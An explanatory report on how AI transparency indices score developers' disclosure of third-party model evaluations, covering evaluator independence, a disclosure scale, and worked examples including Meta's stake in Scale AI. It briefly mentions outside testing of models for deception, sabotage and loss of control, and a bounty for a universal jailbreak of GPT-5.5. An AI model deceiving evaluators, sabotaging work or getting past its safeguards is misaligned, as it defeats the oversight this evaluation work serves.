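# How AI transparency indices define and score disclosure of third-party model evaluations

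## What is an AI transparency index, and why does it look at third-party evaluations?

An AI transparency index is a published scorecard of how much companies tell the public about the AI models they build. The people who run it list facts a company could reveal, such as what data it trained a model on or which dangers it tested for. They then check which of those facts each company has made public and turn the count into a score. The companies are *developers*, meaning they build and release models, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude.

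The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which academics at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023, fits that description exactly. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses.) *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) argued that social media companies had kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, that harm had followed, and that AI developers seemed likely to repeat the pattern. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, fits the description more loosely. Its graders judge how safely companies behave, but most of their evidence is what the companies choose to disclose. Both indices cover whether anyone outside the company tested the model.

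### Evaluations, system cards and the trouble with marking your own work

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, in which the tester sets the tasks and conditions and records the results. For example, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.5 could hack by running it against 15 simulated computer networks and marking the attempts pass or fail, according to the evidence sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A *pre-deployment evaluation* takes place before the model's public release, when a bad result can still lead the developer to delay the release or change the model.

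Developers report many of these tests in a *system card* (or model card), which they publish at release to describe a model's properties, tests and risks. The cards vary widely. The Institute's researchers cite passages as late as page 81 of the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers biology, hacking and deception between pages 2 and 4. The researchers found no mention of hacking risk for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

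Even a long card is the developer's account of its own product, and outsiders have little means of checking it, partly because a test score depends on choices a reader may never learn about. OpenAI measured how often at least one of twelve attempts succeeded on one set of hacking puzzles, but counted single attempts on another. Both measures are reasonable, but they can give very different numbers for the same model. The score also depends on which tools the tester gives the model, and on whether the tester uses the release version or one that refuses fewer requests.

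*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies tend to run a wide range of evaluations that are of limited use to outsiders. The companies often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for others to rerun the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. This omission alone can make a score meaningless, because a model trained on the questions may be repeating memorized answers.

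Readers also cannot see what a developer left out. The developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a product to sell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that a company with careful practices but sparse documentation can score below one with weak practices and thorough documentation, and that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing. It cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its own grades have this problem, because it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

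The obvious remedy is a *third-party evaluation*, in which a body other than the developer tests the model or reviews the developer's own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and a company called Irregular examined GPT-5.5's hacking skills, while Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, looked for signs of deception and sabotage. Governments have also begun to insist on outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

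An auditor that the developer hires is still a third party, but it can be more or less independent. *Independence* means the degree to which an evaluator's ownership, funding, methods, access to the model and right to publish do not depend on the developer.

An outside test also does the public little good if nobody can read the results. A developer has *acknowledged* an evaluation when it reports that the evaluation took place but leaves out the results. The evaluation is *disclosed* once anyone can read the results, though each index sets its own threshold for how much they must contain. A *withheld result* is a finding that someone keeps from the public, in whole or in part, through redaction, a contract or silence.

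### How a composite index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) uses a method from the social sciences called a composite index, which measures something complex by combining many simpler, directly measurable things. The United Nations' Human Development Index measures living standards this way, and Ranking Digital Rights, a group that monitors technology companies, uses the same method to measure corporate accountability.

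The work starts with *indicators*, each of which is one criterion with a definition and a scoring rule. One indicator in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, the human work that goes into making training data. In the 2025 edition, each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample of a satisfactory answer.

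The index team next chooses which companies to score and, for each one, a *flagship model*, the single model on which the company is scored. The team has to choose because a developer can be open about one model and secretive about another. OpenAI, for example, released its speech model Whisper for anyone to download and described it in detail, but did not disclose the size, training data or training method of GPT-4. Bommasani and colleagues chose whichever model they judged most salient or capable. A company's score therefore describes one model at one date. The FMTI team scored OpenAI on o3 in 2025, while the AI Safety Index was using GPT-5.5 by July 2026.

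Then the team gathers evidence. For the first FMTI, it used only what developers had made public by 15 September 2023. For the second, it asked companies to write reports on themselves, which included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. By 2025, fewer companies were willing to do this. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six.

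Two members of the team score every indicator separately and then settle their differences. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements. The FMTI uses *binary scoring*, so each indicator earns either one point or none. Bommasani and colleagues preferred this method because it makes scoring less subjective, though they accept that it can lose valuable information. Companies see their draft scores and can object. In 2023 the eight that objected gained 1.25 points on average. In 2025, when companies could also clarify and update their disclosures at this stage, the average gain was 9.71 points. The team then adds up the points for a total out of 100.

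A developer's score can depend heavily on how an indicator is worded. Suppose an index has an indicator called "outside testing before release" and applies it to two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch. Alder's system card has one sentence on the subject, which states that a laboratory named Corvid tested the model for two weeks and that Alder acted on its advice. Birch's card links to a twelve-page report by Corvid, which found that Birch's model gave usable help with 3 of 20 dangerous tasks. Birch has blacked out the page that describes the tasks.

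| Rule for earning the point | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The developer names an outside body that tested the model before release | 1 | 1 |
| Anyone can read the findings, at least in part | 0 | 1 |
| Anyone can read the findings in full | 0 | 0 |

The facts are the same in every row. Alder's sentence and Birch's report both earn the point under the first rule, and neither earns it under the last. A scheme with partial credit could place Birch in between, but people would then argue over how much to deduct for one blacked-out page. If Birch turned out to own a third of Corvid, a rule about ownership might remove the point altogether.

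The total score then hides this difference. Over the full list of indicators, Alder might beat Birch by 61 to 58 because it has good pages on electricity use and data sources, and the ranking would not show that Birch is the company whose outside test people can read. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that indexes can be reductive and overly subjective. They also warn that companies can learn to raise their scores by disclosing information that earns points but tells the public little. For readers interested in third-party evaluation, the score on that single indicator is usually more useful than the total.

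### Disclosure, conduct and promises

Published scorecards of AI companies measure different things, even where their subject matter overlaps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures disclosure. Its makers come from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, according to the index's own page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025). They scored 10 companies in October 2023, 14 in May 2024 and 13 in December 2025, each time on 100 indicators. They award points for disclosing information, whether or not it is favorable. In the first edition, a developer that stated it did not do something would generally earn the point for that indicator. By the same logic, Birch would keep its point even if Corvid's findings were alarming.

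The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, covering six companies, in November 2024, and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, the latest covering nine. The Institute's staff assemble evidence on 37 indicators, seven outside experts give letter grades for whole areas of practice, and the Institute averages the grades. An expert could read Corvid's report and raise or lower Birch's grade based on its findings about the safety of Birch's model. The grades still depend on disclosure because, apart from a survey that five of the nine companies answered in 2026, the evidence consists mainly of public documents. The experts therefore have little to credit when a careful company discloses nothing.

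SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' written policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed grading such documents from A to F. In SaferAI's December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They excluded system cards, reasoning that a card may record something a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to keep doing it. Birch would therefore get no credit for publishing Corvid's report, but it could get credit for a written promise to bring in auditors. It could keep that credit even if the auditors lacked expertise or independence, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

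These differences are large enough to change how companies rank. SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the AI Safety Index rates Google DeepMind clearly higher. The two ratings are also not fully independent, because the index's grades on safety frameworks use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence, though the Future of Life Institute's own panel does the scoring.

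How any of these instruments treats a third-party evaluation depends on its definition of a third party, its definition of public, and its scoring of results that somebody has partly withheld. The definition of a third party determines whether a laboratory that the developer pays or partly owns would qualify. The definition of public determines whether a sentence in a system card is enough or whether there must be a report that anyone can read.

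## What makes an evaluator independent of the developer?

Outside evaluators of AI models range from government laboratories to individual hackers. Nearly all of them depend on the developer for money, early access to the model or permission to publish.

### Who tests models from outside

Contracted firms test models for a fee. Meta's outside testers for Muse Spark, its flagship model in the 2026 AI Safety Index, included the consultancy Deloitte, the data company Scale AI and the security company Irregular, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute published with the index. Such firms can supply skills a developer lacks, but they also have a reason to keep the developer happy, since it may hire them again.

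Non-profit evaluators tend to specialise in one kind of danger. METR, for example, looks at whether models could carry out AI research on their own, while SecureBio looks at whether they could help someone cause biological harm. METR says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to models and tokens (the units used to measure model use). These organisations are small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and some of his co-authors work for METR and Apollo, so the paper partly reflects evaluators' views of their own field.

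Government institutes have more people and don't depend on fees. The UK's AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. The institutes still depend on developers' cooperation where testing is voluntary. *A Five Step Roadmap to Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* describes one such voluntary framework, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. The institutes also answer to politicians. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and an institute may not meet that standard if its government hopes to attract AI companies or use their models in its armed forces.

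Individual red-teamers attack a model to make it misbehave. Some work for the developer by arrangement, and others compete for prizes. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its forbidden biology questions with one universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards that works across many requests. A prize like this rewards only successful attacks, which avoids the usual concern that paid evaluators will judge a model too favorably. However, entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies and anything they found.

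Auditors check a company against a standard. Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would use confidential documents and staff interviews to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would examine how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave. Developers already hire auditors for ordinary information security, but frontier AI safety auditing barely exists as a profession. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that such auditing would need criteria for auditors as well as audits.

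Finally, researchers can test a released model without asking the developer. They choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they start too late to influence the release and have only a customer's access. For some tests, that limited access is an advantage. A researcher testing whether a company would notice a criminal splitting a harmful project across several accounts has to look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment would spoil the test. Such work can break the company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that legally protect researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice.

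### Testing the model and reviewing the developer's tests

An outsider can test the model directly or check the tests that the developer ran. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use outside assessors. The report uses *confirmation* for checking the developer's work and *robustness* for testing the model by methods that the outsider chooses.

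Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold at which it could do dangerous work unaided. A reviewer could rerun the tests with slightly reworded prompts to see whether the model still falls short. The reviewer could also read the test designs, and might find that the hacking exercises reward skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. Or the reviewer could look for gaps in the developer's argument from its results to its decision to release the model. Reading alone will not reveal a bug in the software that ran the tests, but an outsider who tests the model without seeing internal documents cannot know whether the developer played down its own results.

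The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for outside testing before release and another for independent review of the developer's dangerous-capability tests. In such a review, independent experts verify the facts and process of the tests and judge both their quality and the developer's interpretation of them. In 2026 the Institute's researchers found outside testing for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no mention of an independent review for any of the nine companies.

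Brundage and colleagues describe two such reviews. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and outside experts criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Neither review involved a model that the Institute scored in 2026. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders rarely verify specific claims because developers rarely make claims specific enough to verify.

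In the Frontier Model Forum's third category, *supplementation*, outsiders help the developer build tests for its own use. The Forum counts this as third-party assessment but concedes that its main purpose is not to check safety claims. Meta's list for Muse Spark may include some work of this type, since Meta told the Institute that Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design had helped with threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results. A company that helps design a test is badly placed to give an outside opinion on it.

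### How the indices define independence

The 2023 FMTI defined a third party as an entity significantly or fully independent of the developer. This clearly excludes a subsidiary but sets no limit on payment or part-ownership, so scorers have to decide how much independence is significant. Bommasani and colleagues found that none of the ten developers offered a third-party assessment of how well its safeguards worked, so the question hardly arose for that topic.

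The Future of Life Institute divides independence into four dimensions: institutional affiliation, methodological autonomy, access autonomy and publication freedom. It does not set a pass mark for any of them. Its researchers collect evidence on who the evaluators are, what they earn, what they may test and what they may publish. The expert panel then weighs this evidence.

Affiliation is the most familiar dimension. It covers ownership, money and seats on boards, and outsiders can often check at least some of it.

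Independence of method is harder to judge from a list of evaluators. An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer may still use the developer's questions and scoring. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish between writing an evaluation and carrying it out, though they accept that the boundary can blur. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company has picked.

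Access autonomy concerns how far the developer controls what the evaluator can do with the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Institute that the longest continuous access they gave evaluators before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta capped evaluators' usage, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers. It also matters whether the developer can see the evaluator's work, because a developer that keeps the test questions could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind says it does not log what evaluators type, although some evaluators agree to share it. OpenAI will delete its logs on request where technically feasible.

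The last dimension is freedom to publish. An evaluator that cannot tell the public about a bad result is not very independent, even if the developer neither owns nor pays it. OpenAI lets evaluators publish what they like about tests on a released model, but requires its approval for results from before release. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the findings and decides the final wording.

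An outside researcher with no contract can choose their own methods and publish freely but has no early access to the model. A government institute may have excellent access and no financial tie to the developer, yet keep its findings secret. An index that records only whether an evaluator is independent reduces these differences to a yes or no.

### What developers say about their evaluators' ties

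In question 17 of its 2026 survey, the Institute also asks whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release. It defines independent organisations as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. Read literally, this excludes every evaluator that the company pays, but companies still answered yes and named contractors.

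In Question 18, the Institute asks how independent each named organisation is of the developer. It asks about financial ties, governance ties (such as a shared director) and material commercial dependence, which means that the evaluator relies on the developer for a substantial part of its business. This allows the Institute to record all outside testing and consider the evaluators' independence separately.

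OpenAI gave the fullest answer. The table shows which ties OpenAI said each GPT-5.5 evaluator lacked. It includes METR because OpenAI listed it, although METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly.

| Evaluator | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US government) | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| AI Security Institute (UK government) | Stated | Stated | Stated |
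| METR | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Apollo Research | Not stated | Stated | Not stated |
| Irregular | Not stated | Stated | Not stated |
| SecureBio | Not stated | Stated | Not stated |
| Gray Swan and FAR.AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps do not prove that a tie exists. OpenAI most likely paid Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, since it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though it says some decline. It also gives all of them credits for using its models. OpenAI does not consider these credits a financial incentive because the evaluators spend them mainly on the evaluations. OpenAI mentions Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break the model's safeguards, in its answer to question 17 but not in its answer to question 18.

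The other companies gave much less detail. Google DeepMind said that it checks its evaluators' independence, including governance and commercial dependence, and that it pays them regardless of their conclusions, but it did not describe any particular evaluator's ties. Anthropic and Meta named evaluators but left question 18 blank. The omission matters less for Anthropic, which named only the UK's AI Security Institute. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests, and the remaining four companies did not return the survey.

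Even a full answer is the developer's description of its own evaluators. The Institute could check that description by sending question 18 to the evaluators as well.

### Rules from evaluators and from developers

Several evaluation organisations have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025 eight of them, including METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research lab Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The new standard for independent evaluations promised in Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, is AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result. The Forum also recommends its standards as a baseline for contracts, which developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated in private and kept confidential. SecureBio says it applies AEF-1,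 with additions of its own, to every model it assesses.

Brundage and colleagues go further for audits. They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they own. Banning the whole team from owning shares might leave too few auditors, because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, a separation between auditing and consulting, and a public register of conflicts. They do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some freedom from the product teams.

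Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit firm should not depend on any single client for a material share of its revenue, which would be hard to achieve today. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only the nine companies in the AI Safety Index and charged each the same amount would get about 11% of its revenue from each, which exceeds the stricter limit. With four clients, the share would be 25%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though a firm could also stay under the existing ones by taking on clients outside frontier AI.

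The developers' own document, from the Frontier Model Forum, is much looser. The Forum lists independence of judgement among the marks of a good assessment, values assessors who bring their own methods, and asks them to keep secrets and protect the model. But it sets no rule on ownership, fees or revenue, and it allows open-ended testing to involve a company's own employees, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Using employees this way may be good engineering practice, but it is a poor basis for a claim of third-party evaluation, since the same chief executive can overrule both teams.

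Each side's rules suit its own position. Evaluators want guaranteed access and the right to publish, while developers want to decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. But evaluators have also proposed limits on their own financial ties, which makes their rules more credible than the developers'.

### Scale AI and Meta

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. The following year, in its answer to question 17, Meta listed Scale first among the organisations that had tested Muse Spark before release. Scale tested the model's resistance to harmful requests.

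The Future of Life Institute repeated this in the grading sheet it gave its expert panel. The sheet lists Scale without mentioning Meta's stake in the company, and describes the financial, governance and commercial independence of Meta's evaluators as not specified. A panellist who follows the industry would probably know about the stake, but anyone relying on the sheet alone would have no reason to treat Scale differently from Apollo Research, which is on the same list.

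Under the wording of question 17, Scale should not be included, because a 49% stake is clearly a financial tie. The 2023 FMTI definition also suggests excluding it, but leaves more to the scorer's judgment. Scale does not seem significantly independent when the developer is by far its largest investor and has hired its founder, though a scorer could argue that it is because others own 51%.

Brundage and colleagues propose a ban on auditors owning shares in the developer, but it would not cover this case, where the developer owns part of the evaluator. Their broader demand for freedom from commercial influence would still exclude Scale. Their requirement to disclose financial relationships would also exclude it, but only if someone acted on the disclosure. Illinois's new audit law forbids a financial interest in either direction. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, Scale could qualify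 if it used its own methods and judgement.

Scale may well have done honest and competent work on Muse Spark. It had a record in the field before the deal. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement for the company to test models for the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), with developers free to choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale could still be a reasonable outside tester for a developer with no stake in it. Independence depends on the relationship between the evaluator and the developer, so an index cannot establish it with a list of approved evaluators.

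Scale's involvement doesn't invalidate the rest of Meta's outside testing either. Apollo Research tested for deception and loss of control, and Irregular tested hacking skills, which are arguably the more serious risks. It would be fair to leave Scale out of the count and judge Meta on the other evaluators, though Meta has not described their ties either.

### Does payment compromise an evaluator?

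Scale is an easy case because few people would call an evaluator independent if a developer owns part of it. Whether evaluators can be independent of developers who pay them is more contentious. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many evaluators are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, which puts their objectivity at risk. Brundage and colleagues explain that when evaluators compete for a developer's contracts, each has a reason to cause the least trouble, so standards can slip even if nobody acts dishonestly. They cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a case where the work turned into rubber-stamping.

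OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they keep evaluators independent by never making payment conditional on the findings. This is a sensible minimum, and AEF-1 requires the same. It removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again.

The argument for letting developers pay evaluators starts with the cost of the work. Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide do this work full time. METR, for example, relies on donations. According to OpenAI, it chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was giving priority to a longer joint project with the company. If the most financially independent evaluators are too busy, accepting only them may mean that no outside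 evaluator tests the model before release.

Developers can give evaluators access without paying them. OpenAI says it has no financial tie to METR or the two government institutes to which it gives access. But someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries. Governments can do so, as Britain's does, and so can donors, though neither has yet funded enough evaluators for every major release.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on that developer for access to its models. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report, it may not get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues recognise this pressure, which applies to METR as much as to Irregular. Under a rule based only on fees, an evaluator could therefore qualify as independent even though the developer could still punish it.

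The better proposals have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could assign work and pay for it from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress towards an alternative to developer payment by the end of 2026. Until one exists, a fixed fee from the developer seems an acceptable compromise if the evaluator discloses it and gets only a modest share of its income from that developer. An index could check those terms if evaluators published them, but most contracts are currently confidential.

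## When does a result count as disclosed, and when is it only acknowledged?

After an outsider tests a model, the developer may publish the full results, a sentence mentioning the test, or nothing. The scale below, invented for this report, makes it easier to compare how much disclosure each index requires for a point. No index uses it. In the examples, Corvid, the imaginary laboratory that tested Alder's and Birch's models, has checked whether a model will help with fraud.

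### A scale of disclosure

| Level | What the public gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | The system card has nothing on outside testing |
| 1 | A statement that outside testing took place | Outside experts tested the model before release |
| 2 | The evaluator's name | Corvid tested the model before release |
| 3 | The scope of the test and the evaluator's access | Corvid spent two weeks testing the release version for help with fraud |
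| 4 | The developer's summary of the findings | The model helped with 6 of Corvid's 40 fraud requests |
| 5 | The evaluator's own report | Corvid's account of the test in its own words |
| 6 | A report with methods and data | Corvid's account, plus all 40 requests, the model's replies and the marking rules |

Up to level 3, the developer has only acknowledged the evaluation. The public first learns a result at level 4, so an index can't reasonably set its threshold for disclosure any lower, though it could set it higher. Alder, whose card named Corvid and gave the length of the test, would be at level 2 or 3. Birch, which linked to Corvid's report, would be at level 5.

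The lower levels are still useful. A reader who knows the evaluator's name can look up its owners and clients. Details of access help the reader judge how thoroughly the evaluator could test the model. For example, Google reported that outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a February 2024 version for several weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off. Those testers had a fair chance of finding problems, but a reader can't tell from this description whether they found any.

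When a developer summarizes an evaluation instead of publishing the evaluator's own report, the developer chooses how to describe the results. A summary could accurately say "The model refused most of Corvid's fraud requests" whether the model refused 34 of 40 or only 21. Google DeepMind is one developer that keeps control of the wording.

The top level lets other people rerun the test or dispute the grading. It isn't the right goal for every evaluation, because publishing prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon would aid people trying to make one.

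Disclosures don't always follow the scale's order. A developer can publish findings without naming the evaluator, which skips level 2. The scale also measures how much the public can read, regardless of who published it, so a full report from Corvid would count even if the model's developer never mentioned the test. The scale has no level for a developer that states that no outside party tested its model, because there is no result to disclose, though that statement is more useful than silence.

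### The rule in the 2023 and 2024 indices

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the FMTI have the strictest published rule. Four of the 100 indicators concern third-party evaluation, and Bommasani and colleagues phrased each as a question.

| Subject | Exact wording | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "Are the model's capabilities evaluated by third parties?" | An outside evaluation with public results that the developer's materials contain or refer to |
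| Limitations | "Can the model's limitations be evaluated by third parties?" | Outside evaluation is possible |
| Risks | "Are the model's risks evaluated by third parties?" | The same as for capabilities |
| Mitigations | "Can the model mitigations be evaluated by third parties?" | Outside evaluation is possible |

*Mitigations* are the changes a developer makes to a model to reduce its risks, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. *Limitations* are things the model can't do or does badly.

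For capabilities, a developer has to meet all of these conditions:

- "a third party has conducted an evaluation of model capabilities"
- "the results of this evaluation are publicly available"
- "these results are disclosed or referred to in the developer's materials"

The conditions for risks are the same, with "risks" in place of "capabilities". For risks, Bommasani and colleagues also state that they give no point when results are "not made public (but are disclosed to have been conducted)" or when a reader can't discover the results from the developer's materials. An evaluation that is only acknowledged therefore earns no point, although for risks the scorers may accept a reason for leaving out part of an evaluation.

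The questions about limitations and mitigations begin with "can", so they measure access and fall outside the scale of disclosure. A developer earns these points if outsiders are able to carry out evaluations, "even if no third party has yet conducted them". For limitations, it is normally enough to let people download the model or query it through an API (a connection for other people's software), provided the usage policy doesn't restrict this kind of testing.

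The rule for capabilities and risks is at level 4, which requires the results to be public but lets the developer publish them itself as a summary in its system card. The evaluator's own report, at level 5, earns the same single point, and only if the developer refers to it. Under the FMTI's general standard, a developer must explicitly state the information or point to the document that contains it. Scorers give no points for overly vague statements. A card that says "Corvid found no serious problems" would be a hard case, because it reports a finding but only vaguely.

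For each indicator, Bommasani and colleagues ran a Google search restricted to the developer's own website, using the model's name and a keyword, and read the first ten results in a private browser window. Their search protocol did not include evaluators' websites. They stopped searching once they had one piece of evidence that settled the score, and they saved archived copies so that the evidence would remain if the developer later changed the page.

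The rule strictly requires publication but little else. For a developer's own tests of capabilities or risks, the FMTI required precise measurements reported no later than the model's release. The third-party indicators have neither requirement. A developer could earn the point for an outsider's informal probing of a model six months after release, so the point is not evidence of pre-deployment evaluation. The developer also earns nothing extra if the evaluator publishes its methods and data. The FMTI has separate indicators for whether outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, but they appear to concern the developer's own tests.

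It is also unclear whether a developer would get credit for reporting that no third party had evaluated its model. The FMTI usually credits such answers. For example, a developer gets the point on redress for harmed users if it reports that it offers none. But the notes on third-party evaluation contain no similar provision, and they require that an evaluation has taken place. The developer would probably score zero, the same as one that reported nothing, which seems a mistake in an index of transparency.

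### A pass and a near miss

Suppose two more imaginary developers, Cedar and Rowan, each release a model. Corvid, which has no ties to either, sends both models the same 40 requests for help with fraud, and each model helps with 6. Corvid's own website then posts a report on each model. Cedar's system card links to the report on its model, but Rowan's doesn't mention Corvid.

| Condition for the risks point | Cedar | Rowan |
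|---|---|---|
| An independent outsider has evaluated the model's risks | Met | Met |
| The results are public | Met | Met |
| The developer's materials contain or refer to the results | Met | Not met |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The public can read just as much about Rowan's model as about Cedar's. Both are at level 5 on the scale, but Rowan loses the point because of one missing link. Adding a sentence to acknowledge that Corvid had tested the model probably wouldn't earn the point, because scorers withhold it when a developer fails to link to a key outside document. Rowan could probably earn it by copying the figure of 6 in 40 into the card, credited to Corvid.

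Rowan could not have fixed this after seeing its draft score in 2023, because companies' objections, due within two working weeks, could cite only information that was public on 15 September. It would have been easier in 2024, when companies could disclose new information in their own reports. Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, gives an example in *OpenAI*, its score sheet for GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI had no point for disclosing ways to detect text written by its model. It then told the team that it had withdrawn an inaccurate detector, which implied that it had no working one, and the sheet records this as a new disclosure worth one point. Rowan could presumably have reported Corvid's findings in the same way.

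### Who earned the points

Three of the ten developers, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, earned the capabilities point in 2023. Those three and Anthropic earned the risks point. Every developer earned the limitations point except Inflection, which had not yet given outsiders access to its model. None earned the mitigations point.

Adding the four points together would be misleading, because Amazon would get one out of four for outside evaluation only because people could query its model. Only the capabilities and risks points depend on a published result, and they bear little relation to the overall ranking. Meta came first in 2023 with 54 points out of 100 but earned neither, while AI21 Labs earned both and finished in the bottom three. Of the four developers with the highest totals, only OpenAI earned either point.

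Outside evaluation was also the rarest kind of disclosure about capabilities. Nine developers described what their models could do and eight gave demonstrations. Six published rigorous evaluations of their own, and outsiders could reproduce the evaluations of five. Only three cited a third party's results. Bommasani and colleagues see the same general pattern in the indicators on limitations, risks and mitigations, with fewer developers making substantial disclosures than easy ones.

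The results on risks don't fit that pattern neatly. No developer earned the point for rigorously evaluating intentional harm, such as fraud or hacking, but four earned the point for outside evaluation of risks. This doesn't mean the outside evaluations were better, since the FMTI's criteria required precise measurements of several harms from the companies but only public results from outside evaluators.

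Each score comes with a written justification, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, publishes every indicator's score in an online repository. The justifications for GPT-4 show how the scorers applied the rule. The model earned the risks point for an evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI discussed the evaluation in its system card and pointed readers to a longer account on the Center's website. This is a clear pass at level 5, with the reference in the developer's own materials.

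The capabilities point is more doubtful. Stanford CRFM awarded it for GPT-4's results on school and professional exams. OpenAI had attributed the evaluations on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, to "qualified third-party contractors". For the bar exam, it named CaseText, a legal technology company, and Stanford CodeX, a research centre. The results were public in OpenAI's own report, so the case confirms that a developer's summary is enough. But OpenAI didn't name the Advanced Placement contractors, and contractors are normally paid. The justification doesn't show whether the scorers accepted them as "significantly or fully independent" on OpenAI's word or relied on the bar exam alone. Either way, the rule is strict about publication but did little here to test independence.

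The same score sheet has an example of an evaluation that OpenAI only acknowledged. About 50 outside researchers worked on GPT-4 before its release, and OpenAI used their feedback to improve the model, for instance by adding training data to make it refuse more requests about making dangerous chemicals. Their work earned OpenAI a point under the indicator on whether the developer describes how it released the model, but it isn't mentioned in the justification for the risks point. A company can therefore gain a point by acknowledging outside testers without publishing what they found.

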